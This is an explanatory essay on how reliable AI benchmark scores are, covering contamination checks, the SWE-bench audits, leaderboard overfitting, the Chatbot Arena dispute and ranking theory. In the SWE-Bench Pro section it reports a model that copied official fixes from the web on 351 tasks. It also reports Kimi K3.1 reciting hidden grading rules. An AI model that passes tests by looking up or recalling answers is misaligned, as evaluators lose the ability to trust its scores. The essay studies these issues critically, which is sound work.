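Testers who lack access to the training data can look for signs of memorization in the model's output. In one method, they hide an answer option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. An exact match suggests that the model has seen the question, but the model can sometimes guess the option, for example when the visible options are 2, 4 and 8. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried the method on newly written questions and found that models could still fill in some of the missing options, perhaps because the options followed a pattern.

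Other methods check whether the model assigns high probabilities to the test's text, as it tends to do with text it has memorised. But a model may also assign high probabilities to ordinary text it has never seen. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) also points out that most models available only through a company's online interface don't reveal the probabilities these methods need.

A model reciting test questions that were not in its prompt is much stronger evidence that it was trained on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are trained to continue text but have not yet been trained further to act as assistants. Each model got a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, often in the test's own order. It reproduced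 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with the official solutions, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science test, and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and nothing from OpenBookQA.

These matches had to be complete and nearly word for word, so few of them can be accidents. The exception is WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences that differ in one word. A model that sees one sentence can work out the other without having memorized it, which may explain why all four models reproduced between 12% and 15% of that test. A lack of matches is only weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the answers, because it may have learned some that it doesn't recite under this prompt.

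*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts every recited question as wrong to measure the effect on scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moves it from first to last of the four models. This method exaggerates the effect of the leak. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions remained eligible for credit, and it solved about 86% of those. The same calculation gives about 97% on OpenBookQA. Some of the remaining questions may have leaked too, so these percentages are not reliable measurements of ability. Still, they suggest that ERNIE could have solved many of the recited questions without memorising them. Its first place is unreliable, but the adjusted scores don't show that it is the weakest of the four.

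Similar signs have appeared in finished models. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker examined Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line computer work. The model stated grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in none. In a rerun with one attempt at each of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did this on nine and Kimi K3 on one. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and when asked to list its instructions, the model gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. That example is weak evidence on its own, because a model could know the usual ranges of choir voices from music textbooks. Schaeffer and Räuker found stronger evidence when they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and the model kept following the old rule.

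### Comparing old questions with new ones

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Testers can therefore compare its scores on questions from before and after the cutoff. If a model solves 85 of 100 older questions and 75 of 100 newer ones, some of the older ones may have been in its training data. But the 10-point gap has a standard error of 5.6 points, so chance could explain it. The newer questions may also be harder, or involve software that the training data doesn't cover.

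The method also stops working as a test ages, because every question eventually predates the newest models. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) raises this concern about SWE-bench, a set of software faults discussed below, because some of its problems predate several models' training cutoffs.

When test questions may have appeared in the training data, testers can write a new set as similar as possible to the old one. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues created GSM1k, about a thousand new word problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had memorised some of the old ones or learned their patterns too closely. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

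A recent successor, MaxxBench, applies a similar idea to programming. In 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo took 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and changed their requirements or starting code, so a model that remembers the original solution has to adapt it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are about 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors if the two versions are treated as independent samples of 89 tasks. The evidence for a drop is probably stronger than that, because each changed task corresponds to an original one.

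The cause of the drop is less clear. A twin can be harder than the original, as with the new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. Comparing several models helps, because harder questions should affect all of them, while memorised answers affect only the models that memorised them. The two models in the MaxxBench rerun fell by similar amounts, so harder tasks could explain much of the change. Repeated tuning to a test, known as overfitting, may also cause a drop even if no answers leaked.

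### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench shows how hard it can be to separate contamination from other flaws in a benchmark. Released in 2023, it takes its problems from 12 public Python software projects. Each problem is based on an "issue", a user's bug report or request for a change, that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model is given the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. One set of hidden tests checks that the issue is resolved, and another checks that the rest of the code still works.

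Some of these tests were unfair, because the programmers had written them to check one particular fix. In 2024, OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and published the 500 that seemed sound under the name SWE-bench Verified. Most leading AI developers then reported scores on it.

Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find out whether the models or the test caused the slowdown, OpenAI examined the 138 problems (27.6% of the total) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

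They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of these problems, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the original fix that a good solution didn't need. The tests for one problem used a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the issue. One issue described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others that the programmers had fixed at the same time.

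About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. If no model could pass these legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score achieved.

Yet some models did pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting called edit_only that wasn't in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that the setting was added around version 4.1 of the software. This was correct, and the model had probably learned it from the project's public release notes. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over those six months.

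To look for contamination elsewhere, the company had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes. GPT-5.2 gave the exact change for one problem after seeing a short piece of the issue. For another problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the code that the fix had changed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the issue and the corrected line of code when given only a problem's ID number.

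These transcripts are strong evidence that each model had seen some of the answers. How much this raised the scores is less clear, because OpenAI picked striking examples and didn't say how many of the 500 fixes each model could recall. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark therefore goes further than the evidence it published.

*BenchChecker* (2026) tried to estimate the size of the effect by removing the problems it identified as contaminated and recalculating the scores of the ten leading entries. Overall scores fell by up to 11.8%. On problems that take a programmer one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%, compared with less than 10% on shorter problems. This fits the formula, in which a leak adds most where the model would otherwise do badly, although removing problems also changes the mix of those that remain.

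An earlier study by Liang and colleagues found that models could name the file that needed fixing up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 53% of the time on other code. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) cautions that this gap may have causes other than contamination. Engineers had selected the Verified problems for their clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to find. The paper's own audit checked for such differences and found that contamination was possible for many problems, but confirmed it for fewer.

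In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

### Two faults with opposite effects

Contamination raises scores and unfair tests lower them, so a score in the middle can hide both. If a share w of the problems reject every honest solution, a model that has memorised nothing scores (1 − w)p. If the model has also memorised a fraction c of the official fixes, spread evenly over fair and unfair problems, the score is

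S = c + (1 − c)(1 − w)p

When w is 16.4%, a model that can solve 96% of the problems and has memorised none of the fixes scores 80.3%, while one that can solve 90% and has memorised a fifth of the fixes scores 80.2%. A buyer who saw only these scores would think the two models equally good.

Memorising answers also raises a score more when some tests are unfair. If every test were fair, memorising a fifth of the answers would raise the second model's score from 90% to 92%. On this benchmark, it would raise the score from 75.2% to 80.2%, because the official fix passes even the tests that reject every other correct solution. Success on an unfair problem is therefore a warning sign of contamination, although a model may sometimes guess what the test requires.

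The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed. It couldn't reveal tests so lenient that they accept wrong solutions, because models tend to pass those.

### SWE-bench Pro and its audits

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and many require longer changes to the code. OpenAI found fewer signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. However, a forum post about *AgentSeal*, a tool that searches for public copies of test material, reports 148 cases in which anyone could read the hidden test code in the original project's records. The post says this doesn't prove any model used the code.

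The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. AI agents under human supervision had found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while human engineers had found 249 (34.1%). Both found tests that were too strict, but also some that were too lenient. Lenient tests were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents, and 9.4% according to the engineers.

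If the other broken tasks were impossible to pass honestly, the highest possible honest score would be 75% to 77%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Either the audit was too strict on some tasks, or models passed them by guessing the missing requirements, remembering the fix or looking it up.

Models have certainly looked up some answers. Scale AI, which made SWE-bench Pro, and Reflection AI published a repaired version of the benchmark in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied official fixes from the web on 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved 237 of these when access to the site with the fixes was blocked, so copying gained it the other 114, about a third.

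For the new version, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking tasks that automated reviews had flagged. When they rewrote an unclear instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the official fix had to solve the task from the new text. Of the original 731 tasks, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 and discarded 89. They sorted these tasks by their main fault:

| Fault | Effect on scores | Repaired | Discarded |
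|---|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the instructions never mention | Lowers | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Lowers | 10 | 5 |
| Grading software or its environment is faulty | Lowers | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | Raises | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak | Raises | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Unclear | 15 | 6 |

Of the 480 tasks, 403 had faults that lower scores and 56 had faults that raise them. Many of the repairs only limited the grading software to the relevant tests to keep it from running out of time or memory, so 480 is not an estimate of how many tasks gave wrong results.

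*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, instead found that lenient tests were the most common fault in a random sample of 100 tasks. One task was to add a way to register users without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. A random sample is better suited to finding lenient tests than a search that starts from failures. The audits also used different standards for when a test is too lenient, so the true share of tasks with lenient tests remains uncertain.

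Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scores 87.2%. The improvement came partly from clearer instructions. The engineers rewrote the instructions for 27 tasks, 18 of which every system tested had failed before the repairs. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

Dan and colleagues blocked models from looking up fixes during the test, but could not stop them from using fixes memorised in training. The projects and their fixes are older than all the models tested, so nobody can check for memorisation by comparing results on older and newer tasks. If Opus 5 had memorised half the tasks, and these were no harder than the others, its score would still mean that it could solve 98.8% of the rest. The score would be much less impressive if it had memorised mainly the hard ones. Testers could check this by changing the requirements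 of the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues identify as hardest, as MaxxBench does for DeepSWE, and seeing whether the model still solves them.

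## Overfitting without leaked answers

Suppose the group behind the invented coding test keeps its questions and answers secret and tells developers only their scores. No one can train on the test, but its scores can still become misleading. A developer submits a model, sees 79%, changes a training setting and submits again. If the score rises, the developer keeps the change. Some of these changes make the model better at programming. Others happen to help on these 200 questions but wouldn't help on another 200. After many rounds, the score has risen by more than the model has improved, and the developer has overfitted to the benchmark.

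### Why feedback uses up a test

Developers can safely score a great many models on one test if they choose all the models before seeing any results. For a single model and n questions, the chance that the measured score misses the true one by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. For k models, the chance of at least one such miss is at most k times as large:

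P(any error above ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n))

With 500 questions, the margin of error is 6.1 points for one model, 10.3 points for 1,000 models and 13.2 points for a million. It grows slowly with the number of models because it is on the order of √(log k / n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of questions.

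This reasoning fails when developers use earlier scores to design the next model, because the model is then no longer independent of the test questions. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) analyse this case for competitions with public leaderboards. Suppose a developer learns from each score only whether the latest model beat the previous best. After one score there are two possible next models, after two there are four, and after k there are 2ᵏ. Nobody knows in advance which of these the developer will submit, so the bound has to cover them all. Replacing k with 2ᵏ in the bound turns the logarithm into a multiple of k, and the possible error grows to the order of √(k/n).

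An extreme example shows that such errors can occur. A participant who knows nothing about the subject submits 200 random lists of answers to 500 true-or-false questions. About 100 of the lists score slightly above 50% by luck. The participant then answers every question by majority vote among those 100 lists. The resulting list scores about 64%, though the participant would still get 50% on new questions. Starting from 1,000 random lists, the same method gives about 79%, whereas reporting the best of the 1,000 would give only about 57%.

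### The Ladder

As a remedy, Blum and Hardt propose telling participants less. Their Ladder algorithm stores the best score so far and uses a fixed step size. When a new submission beats the stored score by more than one step, the algorithm rounds the new score to the nearest step, stores it and publishes it. Otherwise it publishes the stored score again.

Suppose the coding test uses steps of three points and the stored score is 82%. A developer whose new model gets 83.5% sees 82% again and can't tell whether the last change helped a little or hurt. A model that gets 86% appears on the leaderboard as 85%. From 82%, the published score can rise at most five more times, however many models the developer submits.

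A smaller step size η reduces the rounding error but reveals more information. There are at most about 1/η improvements, and recording when they happened takes roughly log(k)/η bits. Putting the number of possible records into the earlier bound gives an error of about √(log(k)/(ηn)), and rounding adds up to about η. The two errors balance when η is about (log k / n)^(1/3), and the total error is then of the same order. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even for models chosen in advance.

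In an attack designed to bias a leaderboard as much as possible, the Ladder's scores moved only slightly, while the ordinary method's scores quickly became unreliable. On real submissions from a photo competition with little overfitting, the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from the official one.

The Ladder's guarantee is weak for small tests. With 500 questions and 100 submissions, the formula allows an error of about 21 points, even ignoring its constant factor. A participant with many accounts can also collect more feedback, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Above all, the Ladder requires an organiser who controls the scores, but developers can run a public benchmark such as MMLU on their own computers as often as they like.

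### Reporting the best of many variants

A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score can gain from luck, even if it uses no feedback to design models.

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants of a model on 500 questions, and each variant has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.79 points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true accuracy. A developer who publishes the highest score can therefore expect to report about 83.6%, a gain of 3.6 points from luck alone.

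| Variants tested | Expected lead of the best score, in standard errors | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82.8% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 83.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 84.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 85.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. The gain is also smaller on a longer test. With 5,000 questions, the gain from 27 variants falls to 1.1 points.

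Variants of one model rarely have independent scores, because they tend to fail the same questions. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the 3.6-point gain falls to 1.1 points.

The right correlation is hard to determine. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) trained five variants of a small model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. The variants' results on individual questions had a correlation of about 0.90. But when Yang and Chen averaged each variant's two test scores, as a leaderboard would, the correlation between averages was only 0.46. The variants agreed much less on GSM8K, which contributed 91% of the chance variation in the average because it has far fewer questions than MMLU. The correlation between averages rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole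 MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as the random sample. Across the correlations they consider plausible, 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In 391 of them, chance could explain the higher model's lead even if nobody had tested hidden variants. The top model's lead passed the ordinary significance test, which assumes no hidden variants. It would remain significant if the developer had secretly tried 13 variants, or up to 17 if they were more alike, but not if there had been 27. Hidden selection therefore matters mainly for the few leads that pass the ordinary test.

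The best-scoring of many variants may lead partly because it really is better. Suppose the true accuracies of the 27 variants also vary, with a standard deviation of 1.79 points, the same as the measurement error. The best one would then score about 5.1 points above the average, and half of that lead would be real. Scoring the winner on fresh questions shows how much of its lead is real.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a reporting method for developers who search for the best prompt. The method repeatedly splits a set of questions in two, weights the candidate prompts by their scores on one part, and measures performance on the other. In the paper's experiments with MMLU-Pro, reporting the winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it could overstate its performance and change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat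 the default.

### What happened on Kaggle and ImageNet

The theory describes what can go wrong in the worst case. To find out how often this happens in practice, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for both, but during the competition they see only their public scores. The private scores decide the winner.

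This arrangement measures overfitting directly. Participants can tune to the public part but get no feedback from the private part, so overfitting should make public scores higher than private ones. The split is normally random, so neither part should be harder.

Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of them, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within two points, and either score was equally likely to be higher. Five had larger gaps, but four of these had very small test sets or data from only seven people, and the organisers of the fifth had not split the data at random. The most popular competition received 35,247 submissions (k) on a public test set of 249,344 examples (n). This makes √(k/n) 0.38, so the worst case allows very large errors, yet public and private scores were almost the same.

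Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of mild overfitting. Among the top tenth of submissions, the gaps were larger than chance alone would usually produce, though only about one percentage point in the competitions they examined in detail. They suggest using at least about 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, but say a firm recommendation needs more research.

ImageNet results also suggest that overfitting was limited. The ranking of models barely changed when Recht and colleagues tested them on newly collected photographs. If the newest models had led mainly because researchers were fitting the original test photographs, they should have lost that lead. Accuracy did fall, but this is less informative because the new photographs may have been harder, a problem that Kaggle's random split avoids. Hardt notes that CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, still ranks popular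 models in largely the same order as ImageNet, although more than 15,000 papers have reported results on it.

Part of the explanation may be how researchers use scores. According to the "leaderboard principle" in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, researchers care only whether a model improved on the previous best. Ignoring all other scores discards most of the feedback, much as the Ladder would. Researchers also tend to submit similar models, which gives them fewer independent chances to score well by luck.

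Kaggle is a favourable case, though, because it limits how often participants can submit, and a participant who overfits to the public part of the test set risks losing the prize. When a company announces a language model, there is usually no final test on private questions. Many of the benchmarks it reports are also much smaller than those on Kaggle.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

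P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

The site then converts the strengths to a points scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Users keep writing new prompts, so the site looks harder to overfit to than a fixed test.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard was nevertheless distorted. Many of them worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. They combined records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. From January to March 2025, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site to identify unreleased models that developers were testing under false names.

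They found 27 such variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Developers could test several variants and keep the weaker results private, which is the best-of-many strategy described above. Meta's entry then appeared in second place. According to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), Meta had customised the model to optimise for human preference and should have made this clearer.

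#### How large was the gain?

To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the difference between the identical copies' scores is ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlap. The difference is noise, at about 1.1 standard errors, but a developer who publishes the better of two results benefits from that noise, so the objection doesn't answer the criticism.

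Estimates of how much a developer gains by choosing among variants vary widely. Singh and colleagues simulated this choice and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

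A rough calculation supports a figure of that size for luck alone. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 13 points. That would raise its predicted chance of beating an equal opponent only from 50% to about 52%, but it can matter on a crowded leaderboard, where four models fall within 17 points. Larger gains require variants that differ in how much voters like them, and LMArena considers it good to help developers find the ones voters prefer.

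#### Who receives the data

Developers also receive Arena users' prompts when their models take part in battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with up to 3.3% for one from the startup Reka. Arena's operator had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired.

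These prompts could help a developer prepare for later battles, because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They compared the answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using another model as the judge:

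| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the MMLU score did not improve. LMArena replies that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and no human voters, so it does not measure gains on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose this set because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps on Arena prompts, but weaker evidence that the improvement is useless elsewhere, since practice with chat prompts could make a model a better chatbot without improving its answers to multiple-choice questions.

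LMArena also disputes the claim of unfair access. It says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. It puts the share of open models at 40.9% and says its critics put it at 8.8%. Most of that gap comes from definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), and the two add up to 38.6%.

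#### What changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every result, including those of private variants, and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena did neither. It first adopted a rule that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, the winner's score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and withdraw them. Any model tested anonymously now has a preliminary score until it has enough votes from after its release.

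New votes are the right remedy for luck because they play no part in choosing the winner, but they remove its effect completely only if the old votes are discarded. If 3,000 old votes include a lucky gain of 13 points and still count, adding 2,000 new ones reduces the gain only to about 8. Neither keeping nor discarding the old votes affects what a developer learned from the users' prompts.

### Practising the type of task

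A developer can also use knowledge of a benchmark's tasks to prepare for it, without using its questions or scores. For the coding test, the developer could write 10,000 new exercises that ask for short Python functions and check unusual inputs. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and say it is not malpractice.

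*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 exercises for models that work through a computer's command line. The developers compared these with 3,251 questions and tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, and looked for shared text, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can find leaked questions, but it does not remove the advantage of having practised command-line work, which is the purpose of the exercises.

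Training on such exercises does make the model better at the tasks, so it is hard to call cheating. If practice raises Model B from 79% to 84% on the coding test, someone who needs short Python functions gets a better product. But the higher score is not good evidence of general progress in programming. Model A may be better at programming overall and trail only because its developer wrote no such exercises.

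Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose training every model briefly on the same task-specific examples before comparing them. On MMLU, newer models had seemed to make better use of their training computation than older ones, but the researchers found that both groups followed the same trend after this adjustment. Some abilities are called "emergent" because they seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. After the adjustment, the sudden jumps largely vanished, and accuracy on MMLU began to rise at much smaller sizes.

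A researcher who wants to know if a new training method is better should make the adjustment, because unequal practice could otherwise explain the result. A buyer who will use the model unmodified should not, provided the benchmark resembles the buyer's work. Outsiders can't make the adjustment for models whose developers don't allow further training.

### Goodhart's law

Critics often sum up these problems with Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart himself said that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control.

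The popular form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, is too strong for the evidence here. Accuracy on ImageNet was a target for years and still ranked models well, and tens of thousands of submissions caused little overfitting to the test sets in the largest Kaggle competitions. The law also doesn't predict how quickly a measure fails, or distinguish a score that is a few points too high from a ranking in the wrong order.

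Goodhart's version fits the MMLU result better. Among older models, scores corresponded to the amount of training computation. That regularity broke when developers began preparing their models for such questions, and it returned when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models the same preparation. The measure was still useful, but its scores had to be interpreted differently.

The calculations above are more useful than the law for judging a particular score, because they account for the size of the test and the number of attempts. If a developer ran 27 independent variants, each with a true accuracy of 95%, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and published only the best score, luck would add about three points, twice the gap between the first and fifth models in the Vals AI table.

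## The choices behind a score, and in what sense it can be neutral

Even if a benchmark had a perfect answer key, no leaked questions and no history of repeated tuning, its scores would still depend on its designer's decisions. The designer chooses which ability to test, which tasks represent it, how much each task counts, which setup the models run under, which people to compare them with, and what counts as a pass. Nobody can avoid these choices, because every test needs tasks and a scoring rule.

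### Abilities, tasks and pass marks

If the group behind the hypothetical coding test had cared most about a model's ability to find out what a customer wants, it would have built a different test, and a different model might have scored highest.

Choosing which abilities to test also leaves others unmeasured. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 studies that criticise benchmarks. In one of them, Blagec and colleagues compared the tasks doctors wanted AI for with the medical datasets available for testing it. Most of the datasets did not meet the doctors' needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmark.

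The designer then has to pick tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. ImageNet's makers wanted models to notice fine details, which telling breeds apart requires. But about 12% of the score depends on dogs, so a model that improves only on dogs appears to have improved at recognising objects in general.

A model can also succeed at a task in a way the designer didn't intend. Eriksson and colleagues describe a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues of a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. The model was actually recognising chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, because most of the pictures of collapsed lungs showed one. When the researchers removed the pictures with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. The original score was therefore misleading for untreated patients, who are the ones a hospital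 needs help with.

The rule for what counts as a pass can matter just as much. ImageNet allows five guesses per photograph, which was meant to make up for the roughly 20% of its photographs that have more than one plausible label. But the rule also rewards a model for one good guess among four absurd ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, Irish terrier, mailbox and street sign gets none, even if the picture shows a dog on a street with a mailbox.

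Comparing a score with human performance changes what people conclude from it, and the comparison depends on which human figure is used. GPQA Diamond, for example, has two conflicting expert figures. The benchmark's designer chooses whether to recruit specialists or beginners, how much time to give them, and whether to report the typical person's score or the best one.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

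Suppose a benchmark has a coding part and a science part. Model A scores 80 in coding and 50 in science, and Model B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, A leads 65 to 62.5. If coding counts for 40% and science for 60%, B leads 63 to 62, even though neither model has changed and neither part contains an error.

If w is the weight on coding, the two totals are

A: 80w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 30w

B: 60w + 65(1 − w) = 65 − 5w

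They are equal when w is 3/7, or about 43%. A leads above that weight and B leads below it, so a designer who knew the two models' scores could choose the winner by choosing w.

Even equal weights reflect a choice, because they depend on how the designer divides the subject matter. Suppose the designer splits science into physics, chemistry and biology, and each model scores the same on all three as it did on science. With four equally weighted parts, coding counts for only 25%, and B leads by 63.75 to 57.5. A benchmark that averages over all its questions also has weights, because a subject with twice as many questions counts twice as much.

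An average also treats a point in one subject as equal to a point in another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) criticises this assumption in benchmarks that average results from very different language tasks. B's 15-point lead in science may represent more or less progress than A's 20-point lead in coding, and the scores alone can't show which.

### What voting theory adds

One way to avoid comparing points is to use only the order of the models on each measure. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat each measure as a voter and each model as a candidate. One model then beats another if more measures favour it. They applied this to HELM, a public test suite that records speed and length of answer as well as accuracy. On MMLU's questions about formal logic, three models ranked as follows:

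| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time (less is better) | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length (less is better) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three measures, so there is no overall winner. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. They searched many combinations to find them, so the figure doesn't mean that most combinations produce a cycle.

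The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem has no general solution. His theorem covers any rule that takes rankings of three or more candidates from two or more voters, whatever those rankings are, and always produces one consistent overall ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If every voter prefers A to B, the overall ranking also puts A above B.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two, and not on any other candidate.
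- No single voter always decides the result.

Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Averaging each model's ranks never produces a cycle, but it breaks the condition that the order of two candidates shouldn't depend on the other candidates. Gordienko and colleagues used this method to rank 15 models on high-school world history, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third overall to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Additions like this reversed the order of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

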